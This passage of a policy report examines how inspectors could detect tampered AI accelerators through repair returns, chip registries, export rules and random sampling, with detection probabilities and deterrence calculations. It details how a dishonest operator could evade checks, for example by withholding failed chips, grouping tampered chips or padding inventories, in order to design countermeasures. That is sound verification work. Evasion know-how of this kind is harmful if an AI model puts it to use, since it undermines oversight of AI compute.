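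To stay hidden, the operator has to withhold every tampered chip that fails. If staff mistakenly return 1% of these chips, an inspector who examines every return has a 33% chance of receiving at least one in a year and an 87% chance over five years. If they return 5%, the chance is 87% in the first year. To keep the yearly risk below 5%, they could return no more than about one in 780 of the tampered chips that fail.

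Scanning serial numbers at the loading dock would prevent most of these mistakes. But the scanner would need a list of the tampered chips, which would be strong evidence if it leaked. The more staff who knew the list's purpose, the more likely one of them would be to tell an inspector. The operator could disguise it as a list of chips that had handled confidential data, since some customers already keep failed parts for that reason.

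Tampering might also make chips fail more often. Opening a package or heating a board to change its connections could weaken nearby joints, but no one appears to have published measurements of this effect on AI accelerators. If tampered chips failed three times as often, the operator would have to withhold 120 a year, which would cost about $8 million. If it had a 1% chance of mistakenly returning each one, the higher failure rate would raise its chance of returning at least one in a year from 33% to 70%.

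The operator can't always foresee a failure, but it rarely needs to, because it can decide whether to return the chip after it fails. Surprises matter more when the vendor is already involved, because refusing to hand over a chip would then look suspicious. For example, a vendor's engineer who has come to replace one GPU might find that the one beside it has failed too, or the manufacturer might recall a whole batch. A careful operator would use its own technicians for the tampered servers, though it couldn't prevent a recall.

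Small operators would find withholding harder. Many have few spares and no technicians trained to replace GPUs, so they depend on the vendor. Withholding would also cost them more relative to their size. If an operator owned only 1,000 chips and had tampered with all of them, about 40 would still fail each year, but replacing those would cost 4% of the price of its fleet instead of 0.04%. It would also have no clean chips to send back, so its returns would stop completely.

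The operator may not know about some tampering. A previous owner, a reseller or a dishonest employee could have altered the chips, and the operator would then have no reason to withhold them. It would return them when they failed, so examining returns would be a good way to find them.

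## What rules could account for every removed chip, and who would apply them?

An operator can withhold a removed chip because nobody outside the company knows that the chip has failed or where it went. If an inspector had a list of every serial number, the operator would have to present the chip, prove that it was destroyed, or lie in a record that the inspector can check. Such rules could make removed chips hard to hide, but they do much less about a tampered chip that keeps working.

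### A registry of serial numbers

The registry would record each chip's owner, location and status, such as installed, spare, faulty, returned or destroyed. The manufacturer should make the first entry when it ships the chip, because an operator could leave chips off its own list. Later changes should need confirmation from someone other than the operator. For example, a chip would count as returned only after the vendor had received it and read its number.

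The inspector can then reconcile the registry with what is in the building:

chips at the start + chips received − chips returned, sold or destroyed = chips that should be on site

Suppose the operator of the example fleet withholds the 40 tampered chips that fail in a year. It returns the other 3,960 failed chips, receives 3,960 replacements and buys 40 more chips to replace the ones it withheld. It should now have 100,040 chips, and 40 of them, each with a known serial number, are not working in any server.

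The operator could correct its chip count by also returning 40 working chips as faulty. It would then have 100,000 chips again, but 40 would be dead. An inspector therefore has to count the chips and check that they work.

One way to account for every chip is a roll call, in which each chip listed as installed or spare uses its secret key to sign a fresh message from the inspector. A chip that doesn't sign counts as faulty, and the operator has to return it. Without a roll call, the operator could list dead chips as spares. If it held 6% of its fleet in reserve, as Alibaba does, 40 dead chips would be less than 1% of the reserve. Spares can't sign while they're on a shelf, so staff would have to install them in a test server first. An operator that had extracted a dead chip's key could still use it to sign from another machine.

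### From fault to return

Automatic fault reports would give the operator less control over whether a chip is declared faulty. An H100 already raises a flag when it can no longer repair its memory. If the chip signed that flag and sent it to the registry, the period for returning the chip could start at once. The rule would have to cover only faults that qualify for a replacement, because most errors go away after a restart or a reset. Altered firmware might suppress the flag, and a chip that fails suddenly can't send one, so a chip that stops reporting would also have to be treated as faulty.

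| Rule | What it makes harder | What the operator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Registry with regular reconciliation | Quietly replacing a failed chip from spares | List a dead chip as idle, or use chips that never entered the registry |
| Roll call and automatic fault reports | Listing a dead chip as a working spare | Falsify the reports or use a stolen key |
| Compulsory return | Keeping or scrapping a failed chip | Damage the chip before shipping it |
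| Witnessed destruction | Pretending to have destroyed a chip | Destroy the evidence, if nobody examines the chip first |
| Monitored exits | Sending a chip to an outside workshop in secret | Repair or store it inside the building |
| Limits on private repair | Putting a failed chip back into service unseen | Leave a chip with a minor fault running |

Vendors already ask customers to return failed parts within 10 days, so a compulsory return rule could use the same deadline. The penalty would have to be more than the price of a new chip, because a dishonest operator would gladly pay that price. Customers who now keep failed parts for confidentiality could instead have them destroyed in front of an inspector. But the inspector should first confirm each chip's identity and look for alterations, or operators would have an approved way to get rid of tampered chips.

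Monitored exits need the least new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had access. For repairs, someone would also scan each departing chip and match it to a registry entry. One person can carry a GPU module, so cameras at the loading dock would not be enough.

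A ban on private repair would be harder to justify, because owners of out-of-warranty chips may have no other way to get them repaired. A milder rule would let registered workshops repair chips as long as they report each serial number and any sign of alteration. The same reporting duty would have to cover in-house repairs at companies like Google and Amazon.

### Chips that never leave service

At a failure rate of 4% a year, roughly 815 of the operator's 1,000 tampered chips would still be working after five years, so they would not have come out for repair even if the operator followed every rule about removed chips.

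The operator can also delay the removal of chips that do fail. It could gather a year's 40 dead chips in five servers, which hold only 0.04% of the fleet's places, and record all five as idle. A roll call that included idle servers would expose this, unless the operator could forge the answers. A tampered chip that still works and answers correctly would pass the roll call.

When the operator eventually replaces the whole fleet, a registry could require it to hand over all these chips, but a forbidden training run may have finished years before then. The operator could also put the old chips in storage or keep using them for lighter work. Finding tampered chips while they are still in use requires some way of examining working chips.

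### Would low returns reveal cheating?

Without a registry, an inspector could not reliably detect the 40 missing chips in the example from a drop in the number of chips coming back. The yearly count has a standard deviation of about 63 from chance alone, so a shortfall of 40 is only about 0.6 standard deviations.

With 10,000 tampered chips in the fleet, 400 failed chips would be missing from the returns each year. That shortfall is 6.3 standard deviations, far too large to attribute to chance, provided the inspector knows how many chips should have failed. But if the inspector's estimate of the failure rate is 10% too low, the expected number of returns falls to 3,600, the same as the number that arrive, and the shortfall goes unnoticed.

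The table includes a typical error of 10% in the estimate as an additional source of variation, so the combined standard deviation is √(63² + 400²), or about 405 chips.

| | 1,000 tampered chips | 10,000 tampered chips |
|---|---|---|
| Returns missing each year | 40 | 400 |
| Standard deviations, if the inspector knows the true failure rate | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Standard deviations, if the estimate has a typical error of 10% | 0.1 | 1.0 |

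Waiting doesn't help much. After 10 years, the smaller operator would be 400 returns short of an expected 40,000, only two standard deviations, and any error in the expected number caused by a wrong failure rate would have grown as fast as the shortfall. To make 400 missing chips in one year stand out by three standard deviations, the inspector would have to know the failure rate to within about 3%, but one of Meta's two research clusters failed nearly three times as often as the other even though they had the same design.

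Comparing parts of the same fleet is more promising. If the registry records which server each chip came from, the inspector can divide the example fleet into 100 blocks of 1,000 chips and compare their returns. Each block should return about 40 chips a year, give or take six. If the operator kept all its tampered chips in one block and withheld every one that failed, that block would return none. Even if chips there failed at only a quarter of the usual rate, the chance of a year without failures would be about 1 in 22,000.

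The operator could avoid this pattern by scattering the tampered chips, but a large training job runs best on chips with fast connections to each other. It could also move clean chips into the suspicious block and return those as faulty, but a registry that logged every move would show chips arriving shortly before they "failed". A block could have few returns for innocent reasons, such as better cooling or a newer production batch, so inspectors can use the result to decide where to look, but not as proof of cheating.

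### Existing rules on replaced parts

Service contracts already provide some of the information a registry would hold. NVIDIA's support doesn't transfer to a new owner, so the company can link a failed chip to a named customer while a contract lasts. A regulator could build on this by making further support depend on the return of every failed chip.

US export law already requires the return or destruction of some replaced parts. Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to many countries, but standing permissions called license exceptions let them ship without applying each time. One of these, listed in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, covers repairs. *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* lets a company export replacement parts one for one. The old part must be either destroyed abroad or promptly returned to the supplier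 of the new one or to a foreign firm that the supplier controls.

The exception applies to AI chips. eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* rules out most exceptions for advanced chips going to a group of countries that includes China, but leaves RPL available. The original equipment must have been exported lawfully, so smuggled chips don't qualify. The government can also require, as a condition of the original license, that any replacement have its own license.

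Companies also may not use RPL to send parts abroad for future use, although they can refill an authorized stock as the customer uses it up. An overseas operator that relied on RPL would therefore struggle to collect enough spares to replace its withheld chips, unless it had also bought extra GPUs under an ordinary license.

The size of the replaceable unit may also matter legally. The rules for parts cover subassemblies, such as a circuit board with its components, but not "major subsystems" made up of several subassemblies. A single GPU module probably qualifies as a part, but a rack-scale tray with four GPUs and two CPUs might not. The tray would then have to meet separate conditions for replacing defective equipment. In the countries where those conditions apply, they also require the defective equipment to be destroyed or returned.

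As a basis for inspection, RPL has several gaps:

- The old chip can be destroyed instead of returned, and nobody has to witness it.
- Exporters must keep a certificate of destruction or return for certain military items and security scanners, but this special rule doesn't cover AI chips.
- The duty arises only when someone exports a replacement under the exception. An operator that withholds a chip and never asks for a replacement owes nothing.
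- The exception concerns exports, so it doesn't apply to repairs within the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, could close the first two gaps by extending the certificate requirement to AI chips and insisting on a witness. This would be a modest change, because BIS's *How to use License Exception RPL* already says exporters must arrange for the return or destruction of replaced parts.

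The exception might also help an inspector return chips. Its definition of "servicing" includes inspection and testing, so a defective chip examined in the United States could in many cases go back without a new license. But the provision refers to goods that are defective or that the user has found unacceptable, so a working chip picked at random might not qualify.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill meant to stop AI chip smuggling, was not yet law as of early December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more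 than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, though the final text had not been released.

The bill dates from May 2025 and gained support after the Supermicro indictment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it the following week, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

The proposed duty to report tampering has weakened over time. Under an August 2025 version of the legislation (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), license holders would have had to promptly report any credible information that someone had tampered with a chip or tried to. A Michigan congressman proposed a later version in June as an amendment to the defense bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Under that version, the Commerce Department "may" require reports, but doesn't have to, when a security mechanism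 can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there is evidence of tampering. The final text could differ from both.

The June version would let Commerce keep a registry of exported AI chips, with each chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers, shippers and others to supply the information. But it would not require anyone to return a failed chip.

The bill mentions repairs only under one of the security mechanisms it lists. That mechanism is a regular statement, by a US company or another organization that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for. To use this option, the US company must certify that it securely controls the chips' operation and disposal, and any repairs that it carries out or directly supervises. This comes close to limiting private repair, but a company could avoid it if Commerce accepted another mechanism,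 such as location checks.

On-site audits are another option on the list. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version calls these audits "periodic" but doesn't require them to be random, so an operator might have time to hide incriminating chips. The June version has the same wording, though Commerce could still choose random dates when it writes the detailed rules.

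The bill also has a narrower purpose than inspection for tampering, because it is about chips that have gone to the wrong place. Its requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, so it would not cover an American operator that altered chips in its own data center. Commerce would, however, have to report within two years on how easily someone could defeat the security mechanisms, and estimate the cost of large-scale tampering. That would help show whether altering 1,000 chips, as in the example, is realistic.

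### Choosing an inspector

| Inspector | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Has the sales records, the design files and the returned chips | Would be investigating its own customers |
| Accredited auditor | Doesn't depend on chip sales and could hire more staff as the work grows | No accreditation system exists yet |
| Export-control officers | Can use legal powers and penalties | Few officers, and authority mainly over exported chips |
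| Treaty body | Could include inspectors from rival states | Would have to be created, and would need the manufacturer's help |

The manufacturer could start applying the rules soonest, and NVIDIA is already taking on part of this work. The company announced on November 30 that neoclouds outside the United States (neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) must use its free monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A new compliance chief will report to NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to its board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

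The software won't replace a registry of removed chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research center CSET that the software can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. It might therefore detect that a chip has left the country, but not that it has moved from a server to a storeroom. NVIDIA has given no start date for the requirement.

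NVIDIA's commercial interests are a more lasting problem, because a company that earns billions from large operators has a reason not to search thoroughly for their violations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Congressman Bill Foster, a supporter of the Act, NVIDIA representatives told him privately that the company could carry out the Act's tracking measures. NVIDIA's trade association had publicly called the same measures "potentially infeasible".

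Independent auditors would avoid some of that conflict. Avellar (2026) suggests in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS could accredit private auditors to make up for its shortage of staff and money. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in 2027, but Avellar thinks even that would not fully close the gap. Auditors bring risks too, such as the "friendly" auditor alleged in the Supermicro case. The regulator should therefore assign the auditor, and the operator should not be able to choose or dismiss one.

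Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but too costly for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Video inspections are cheaper, but an operator could stage them or fake the video with AI. Inspecting returned chips costs less because many of them arrive at a few repair centers, where one auditor could watch the examination of chips from many operators.

Export-control officers have the strongest legal position because they can back an inspection with penalties. Lawmakers approved a bill in April to station more of these officers abroad, according to a committee record (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They would still be too few to examine thousands of chips, and they usually need the host government's cooperation to enter a data center. Their time would be better spent following up gaps in the registry and suspicious findings from the auditors.

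None of these inspectors would satisfy two rival governments that wanted to check each other. China is unlikely to accept the word of an American manufacturer whose software can track chips for US government audits. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, July 2026) reports that China has already objected to the US chip bills. The United States would have similar doubts about a Chinese manufacturer. A treaty body could let both sides watch the same examination, but it would still depend on the manufacturer for design files and records of genuine chips.

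A domestic or export-control scheme should probably divide the work. The manufacturer would open and test the chips, an auditor assigned by the regulator would watch and keep the registry, and government officers would investigate discrepancies. Under a treaty, inspectors from both sides would replace the auditor. They would also need reference chips that they had picked themselves from the manufacturer's stock, so that they didn't have to rely entirely on the manufacturer's description of an unaltered chip.

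## How could random selection be mixed in?

To find tampered chips that still work, an inspector has to examine chips that the operator didn't choose. Random selection makes this possible, and the repair process already has most of what random selection needs: spare parts, carriers, a laboratory and technicians who swap modules. How well random selection works depends mainly on which list of chips the inspector draws from.

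### What to draw from

The easiest change is to pick some of the returned chips at random for deeper examination. Neither the operator nor the laboratory's staff could then predict which chips will be picked. But this doesn't affect which chips the operator sends back. If the operator withholds every tampered chip that fails, the returns contain no tampered chips for a random sample to find.

In same-server selection, when an outside engineer opens a server to replace a faulty chip, the inspector's system picks one of the other seven at random, and that chip comes out too. A tampered chip can then come out because another chip in its server failed. If the operator did nothing to prevent this, about 1% of these extra chips would be tampered, the same share as in the whole fleet, so inspecting 300 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip.

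The operator can prevent it, though, by keeping outsiders away from the servers that hold tampered chips. If it has put one tampered chip in each of 1,000 servers, its own staff will have to handle all of the about 320 chips that fail in those servers each year. If it has filled 125 servers with tampered chips, only about 40 chips a year will fail in them, which is no more than it already has to withhold. Same-server selection therefore works against an operator that scattered its tampered chips or doesn't know where they are, but not against one that grouped them.

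Fleet-wide selection draws from the full inventory, so a chip's chance of selection doesn't depend on whether it fails or who opens its server. In the example fleet, 300 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one tampered chip and add only 7.5% to the 4,000 chips that already leave service each year.

| Drawn from | How the operator could avoid detection | How hard that is |
|---|---|---|
| Returned chips | Withhold the tampered chips that fail | Easy: about 40 chips a year |
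| Servers opened for repair | Keep outsiders away from servers with tampered chips | Easy if it has grouped them; about 320 failures a year if it has scattered them |
| The whole inventory | Leave tampered chips off the inventory | Hard if the manufacturer's sales records list them |

Randomly drawn chips are also easier to examine than returned ones. Most of them work, so they can start up, sign a message and produce their logs, and most have no repair marks for an inspector to mistake for tampering. But the owner wants them back, so the inspector would have to pay for any that a test destroyed.

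The closest published design is the "random return request" that Avellar proposes for exported chips. BIS would draw serial numbers from a registry and tell the owners to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chip's identity and send it back. A chip that arrived late, showed signs of tampering or never came would lead to an investigation or an on-site audit. Avellar rates the method as highly effective but new, and suggests starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

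Avellar argues that the requests would add only a small fraction to the swaps that data centers already make, citing a replacement rate of 0.45% a year from the Delta supercomputer. Whether that holds depends on how many chips BIS requests. At 0.45%, the example fleet would replace 450 chips a year, and 300 random draws would increase that by two-thirds. A search for smuggled chips needs far fewer draws, because smugglers usually move a large share of a shipment. If half of an owner's chips were gone, five random requests would have a 97% chance of naming at least one missing chip. Finding tampering that affects only 1% of a fleet would take many more requests.

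### A fleet-wide draw, step by step

A draw from the whole fleet could work like this:

1. The operator commits to an inventory of every chip it has, including spares and faulty ones.
2. A random number that neither side controls selects the chips.
3. Each selected chip that the inventory lists as working signs a fresh message within minutes, to show that it still works.
4. Within 48 hours, a technician removes the chip in front of a vendor's engineer or an auditor, who records its serial number and seals it in a tamper-evident bag. The operator fills the gap from its spares.
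5. The chip travels to the examination site by the same route as a repair return.
6. The inspector examines it and sends it back, or the operator receives a different chip if it no longer trusts this one.
7. A selected chip that doesn't arrive counts as a failed inspection.

The order of the first two steps is essential because an operator that could edit the inventory after the draw could remove any tampered chip that was selected. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a protocol called NoCherry to prevent this. They designed it for auditing private datasets, such as secret AI test questions, but it would work the same way for a list of chips.

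In NoCherry, the owner of the list first computes a hash of each entry, a short code that anyone can recalculate from the entry but that doesn't reveal it. The owner mixes a secret random value into each hash so that nobody can guess the entry by trial and error. The owner then signs the list of hashes and sends it to several independent servers, which record when it arrived. The sample is picked using a random value from a public beacon, a network of computers that jointly publish an unpredictable value every three seconds. NoCherry uses the value published two rounds after the one current at signing. For each selected entry, the owner reveals the original and its secret value, and anyone can check that they match the hash. A laptop took about 0.2 seconds to commit a list of 100,000 entries, the size of the example fleet.

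Rival governments may not want to rely on a beacon that someone else runs. Each could add a secret number, committing to it before the beacon's value appears and revealing it afterward. Combining the two secret numbers with the beacon's value gives a result that neither side can control, as long as both reveal. But the side that reveals last can work out the result first, and might refuse to reveal its number if the result is unfavorable. If the draw then went ahead without that number, that side would have been able to choose between two results. Refusing to reveal therefore has to count as a violation.

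Secretly repeating the draw is a similar trick. Karamuk and colleagues consider a draw of 100 items from a list of 1,000, ten of them bad. The sample has a 35% chance of missing all ten. If the owner can secretly draw five times and show only the best result, that chance rises to 88%. In the example fleet, five tries would raise the operator's chance of escaping 300 draws from 5% to 22%. NoCherry prevents this by giving each draw a name agreed in advance, and an honest server refuses to register a second list under the same name. The inspector also asks the servers directly which list they hold, so the owner can't abandon a bad draw and blame a network fault.

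### Short notice and sudden failures

Avellar's deadline of 24 to 48 hours is meant to show that a chip was already in the right country. It also limits what an operator can do to evidence of tampering. In two days, an operator can't undo a hole drilled in a package, but it could restore the approved firmware or destroy the chip. Destroying the chip is risky because the signature in step 3 proves that the chip was working when it was selected.

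Genuine failures in that window are very rare. At a failure rate of 4% a year, a given chip has about a 0.02% chance of failing within two days, so an honest operator making 300 draws a year would see a drawn chip fail in that time about once in 15 years. A dishonest operator with 1,000 tampered chips would expect three of them to be drawn each year. If it destroyed each one, the pattern would be obvious within months.

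The penalty for handing over a dead chip, or no chip at all, has to be at least as severe as the penalty for handing over a tampered one. Otherwise, a dishonest operator would always hand over a dead chip or none. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can be treated as a sign of a real violation, and that an agreement could also define refusal as a procedural violation in itself. The second option is easier to apply because nobody has to prove what the missing chip contained.

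A single lost chip could be an accident, so a sensible first response is to examine more chips. The inspector could ask for the other seven in the same server and several from the servers around it. This would find others at once if the operator had grouped its tampered chips. If it had scattered them, the inspector would learn little from the neighbors and should draw more chips at random instead.

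The operator might also claim that it had shipped the chip out just before the draw. Baker suggests making data centers and storage sites keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on, as nuclear inspectors sometimes require for nuclear material. For a failed chip, the vendor's receiving record would show whether the operator's claim was true.

### Is the inventory complete?

Random selection removes the operator's bias only for chips on the list. Karamuk and colleagues state that their protocol can't show that the list is complete. If the operator left its 1,000 tampered chips off the list, the inspector could examine all the remaining 99,000 and find no tampering.

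Keeping the list secret makes this worse. The operator could list 1,000 clean chips twice in place of the tampered ones, and the inventory would still have 100,000 lines. Because the secret values differ, the two hashes of the same serial number would look unrelated. With 300 draws, the chance of selecting both copies of even one chip is less than 1%. Someone other than the operator therefore needs to see the serial numbers and compare them with sales records. The manufacturer or an auditor could do this without passing the list to a rival government.

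Inspectors can also look for chips that the operator left off its list. Baker proposes "undeclared item inspections", in which inspectors count the chips in a server room and read the identifiers of some of them. If the operator had left 1,000 of its 100,000 chips off the list, reading the identifiers at 300 randomly chosen positions would have a 95% chance of finding at least one unlisted chip. Nobody would have to remove the chips, since each could send its identifier in a signed message. This works only in buildings that the inspectors know about.

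Shavit would start the list at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at the necessary level of detail, so a group of governments could count the chips as they left and record each change of owner in a shared directory. If chips or unfinished wafers disappeared on the way, the last holder would be responsible. Random inspections would check the directory as well as the chips, because an operator who couldn't produce a selected chip would have to explain where it went.

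### When a whole board has to come out

In some servers, technicians replace a baseboard with eight chips on it rather than a single chip. If the operator has grouped the tampered chips on the same boards, chips on a board are not independent draws, so pulling 38 boards is not equivalent to making 304 independent draws.

The example fleet has 12,500 boards. If the operator has put one tampered chip on each of 1,000 boards, 8% of the boards contain one, and the chance of finding it among 38 boards is:

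1 − 0.92<sup>38</sup> ≈ 96%

If it has filled 125 boards, only 1% of boards are affected:

1 − 0.99<sup>38</sup> ≈ 32%

An inspector would then have to pull about 300 boards for a 95% chance. That would take 2,400 chips out of service, 60% of the number that leave each year for repair. The inspector doesn't have to examine all of them, however:

| Boards pulled | Chips examined | Chance if 1,000 boards have one tampered chip each | Chance if 125 boards are full of them |
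|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | All 304 | 96% | 32% |
| 300 | 300, one chosen at random per board | 95% | 95% |
| 300 | All 2,400 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Examining one random chip from each of 300 boards works equally well in both cases. It takes as much laboratory work as examining the 38 boards, but about eight times as many boards must be removed. Inspectors should plan for tampered chips being grouped, since grouping also makes withholding easier. The same reasoning applies to four-GPU trays. Inspecting 75 trays is enough if each tampered chip is in a different tray, but about 300 are needed if the tampered chips fill 250 trays.

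### How many draws are enough?

Shavit estimates 771 inspections a year for a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations among 100,000 H100s, more than twice the 300 in the example. The estimate is higher mainly because fewer chips are involved. Spread over a year, the run needs only 314 H100s, assuming they work at full speed, whereas the operator in the example has tampered with 1,000.

The number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the fleet. An operator with 1,000 chips would need only seven a year, because the run would occupy almost a third of its chips. An operator with ten million chips would need about 77,000.

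Two of Shavit's assumptions need updating, with opposite effects on how many chips an inspector must sample. The same training run needs fewer chips if they are faster, so the inspector must sample more to find one that was used. But real training runs don't use a chip's full capacity, so they need more chips than Shavit assumes, and the inspector can sample fewer. The table applies his formula to a fleet of 100,000 chips, with the same 90% chance of detection. It uses one of his speeds for future chips and an illustrative utilization of 40%.

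| Year-long training run | Chips involved | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations on H100s at full capacity (Shavit) | 314 | 771 |
| The same run on chips three times as fast | 105 | About 2,300 |
| The same run on the faster chips at 40% of capacity | 262 | About 925 |
| A run ten times as large on the faster chips at 40% of capacity | 2,616 | About 92 |

Drawing 300 chips seems adequate for finding tampering if about 1,000 chips have been altered, but not if the operation is smaller. If the operator had tampered with only the 262 chips in the third row, 300 draws would find one about 54% of the time, even with a perfect examination. Shavit points out that as algorithms improve, training a model of a given ability also takes less computation, so inspectors looking for a fixed level of ability would need increasingly large samples.

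Shavit's figures guarantee detection only for runs of at least twice the legal limit. A fingerprint saved before a run crosses the limit does not prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there. A regulator could compensate by halving the threshold it uses to set the sample.

The operator gains little by trading the number of chips against the length of the run. If it uses a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, each chip is exposed to ten times as many random draws, and Shavit finds that the chance of detection falls by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either, and it is worse for the operator if it tampers with the chips, because the alterations remain after the run ends.

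Splitting the run among several companies is a more serious problem. Each would contribute a small part of its fleet, so inspecting any one company would probably find nothing. Shavit proposes treating all the chips in the world as a single fleet. For ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear material. Baker's rough estimate for 2.5 billion chips is 58,000 to 580,000 inspections a year, depending on whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 10,000. For comparison, he puts the number of items in the IAEA's yearly inventories at about 140,000.

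A rate of 1,000 chips per inspector is plausible for reading serial numbers and logs, especially if the chips come to a central site. Using microscopes and X-rays to look for physical tampering would be slower. Even at a tenth of that speed, three full-time inspectors could handle the example fleet's 300 draws.

### Dividing the effort

Suppose a random draw costs five times as much as examining a chip that has already come back for repair. Examining returns is then better value only if tampered chips come back more than a fifth as often as other chips. They probably do if the operator doesn't know about the tampering. If the operator is hiding it, tampered chips may not come back at all, and random draws would then be better value despite their higher cost.

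The inspector doesn't know which situation applies, so it makes sense to inspect both returned chips and randomly selected ones. The quick checks could cover every return, which would force a dishonest operator to go on withholding its failed chips. The slower examinations should go mainly to the randomly selected chips.

Ordinary computer security has a precedent for such a mixture. A standard control from NIST, the US standards institute, lets an organization inspect equipment for tampering at random, at fixed intervals, or when something suggests a need. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) quotes this control and recommends techniques such as X-ray examination and electrical testing for critical hardware, before first use and periodically afterward.

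Inspectors can use repair records to focus random draws on servers that no outsider has seen opened. In the example, a server has a 20% chance of going five years without a chip failure. If outside engineers handled every repair on the honest servers, there would be about 2,500 honest servers that no outsider had seen opened after five years. If the operator kept outsiders away from its 125 tampered servers, the group would grow to about 2,600, and nearly 5% of its chips would be tampered, five times the share in the fleet. An inspector would then need 62 draws from this group, instead of 300 from the whole fleet, for a 95% chance of finding a tampered chip. Real failures cluster, so more honest servers would go unopened and the advantage would be smaller.

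Such targeted draws should supplement the random ones. If the inspector checked only unopened servers, an operator who learned the rule could hide tampered chips in servers that outsiders had recently opened. Requiring a minimum number of random draws from the whole fleet keeps every server open to inspection.

### Is a modest chance of exposure enough?

A 95% chance of detection may be more than deterrence requires. This argument comes from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) introduced the concept of a covert adversary, someone who will cheat unless they expect to be caught, which Shavit later borrowed. Aumann and Lindell thought this described many companies and governments, for which exposure would be too embarrassing. Their security guarantee is the deterrence factor, the minimum probability that an attempt to cheat will be detected, which can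 be well below 100%.

Their own method resembles a spot check. One party prepares several encrypted versions of a calculation, and the other opens all but one to see whether they are honest, then uses the one that is left. With three versions, the deterrence factor is one-half. Raising it to about nine-tenths takes ten, along with a similar increase in another part of the protocol. Accepting a lower chance of detection therefore saves a lot of work, and the same is true of chips:

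| Draws a year from the example fleet | Chance of finding a tampered chip | Enough to deter if getting caught costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 9 times the gain from cheating |
| 39 | 32% | About 2 times the gain |
| 300 | 95% | About a twentieth of the gain |

The last column uses Avenhaus's condition for when a state obeys a treaty. This condition depends on a penalty that nobody can measure in advance, and on whether the operator believes the penalty will follow.

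Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this reasoning to a pause in AI development between two rival powers. In the paper's main example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, getting away with a secret breakout is worth 3.2, and getting caught leaves both in an open race worth 1.0. Cheating stops paying once the chance of getting caught reaches:

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

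These values are illustrative. By this standard, 39 draws a year from the example fleet would be enough. But as Gan points out, a country that cheats anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence at this level works only if the other side weighs the risks and benefits as the inspector expects. A government that values winning more, or doubts it will be punished, may take the risk.

Aumann and Lindell also acknowledge that their guarantee does not rule out successful cheating. In the strictest version of their definition, a cheater who is caught gains nothing. They compare the weaker versions to letting a caught bank robber keep the money. Chip inspection usually gives the weaker kind of deterrence, because by the time an inspector finds a tampered chip, the operator may have finished training the model and copied it elsewhere.

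Detection also has to come in time for the other side to respond. In Gan's example, a country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader if it began cheating at the start of the pause. If it began two years later, it would need only 5.7 months, because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. A 32% chance of detecting tampering within that shorter time would take about 80 draws a year instead of 39, and a 95% chance would take about 625 instead of 300. A fixed number of draws a year would therefore offer less protection as the pause went on.

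Ambiguous evidence weakens deterrence further, because other governments may believe an operator that blames someone else for an alteration. If a discovery led to a penalty only half the time, the chance of finding a tampered chip in Gan's example would have to double to 64%, which would take about 100 draws a year.

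## How have other fields used maintenance as a time to inspect?

Nuclear inspectors, airlines and businesses with card terminals all make checks when equipment is already open or about to leave for repair. Airlines and businesses want to find any problem, but nuclear inspectors, like chip inspectors, have to allow for the possibility that the operator may want them to miss one.

| | Nuclear refueling | Engine shop visit | Terminal repair | AI chip repair |
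|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the timing | The operator, but the reactor needs fuel | The airline, up to a deadline | The business, when a terminal fails | The operator |
| What the inspector can reach | The whole core | Each critical part that mechanics take out | One terminal | One chip, tray or board |
| Who might cheat | The state and its operator | Usually nobody | Criminals, sometimes posing as repair staff | The operator |
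| Other checks | Seals, cameras, interim and surprise visits | Limits on flights or years in service | Regular checks of every terminal | None yet |

### Reactors at refueling

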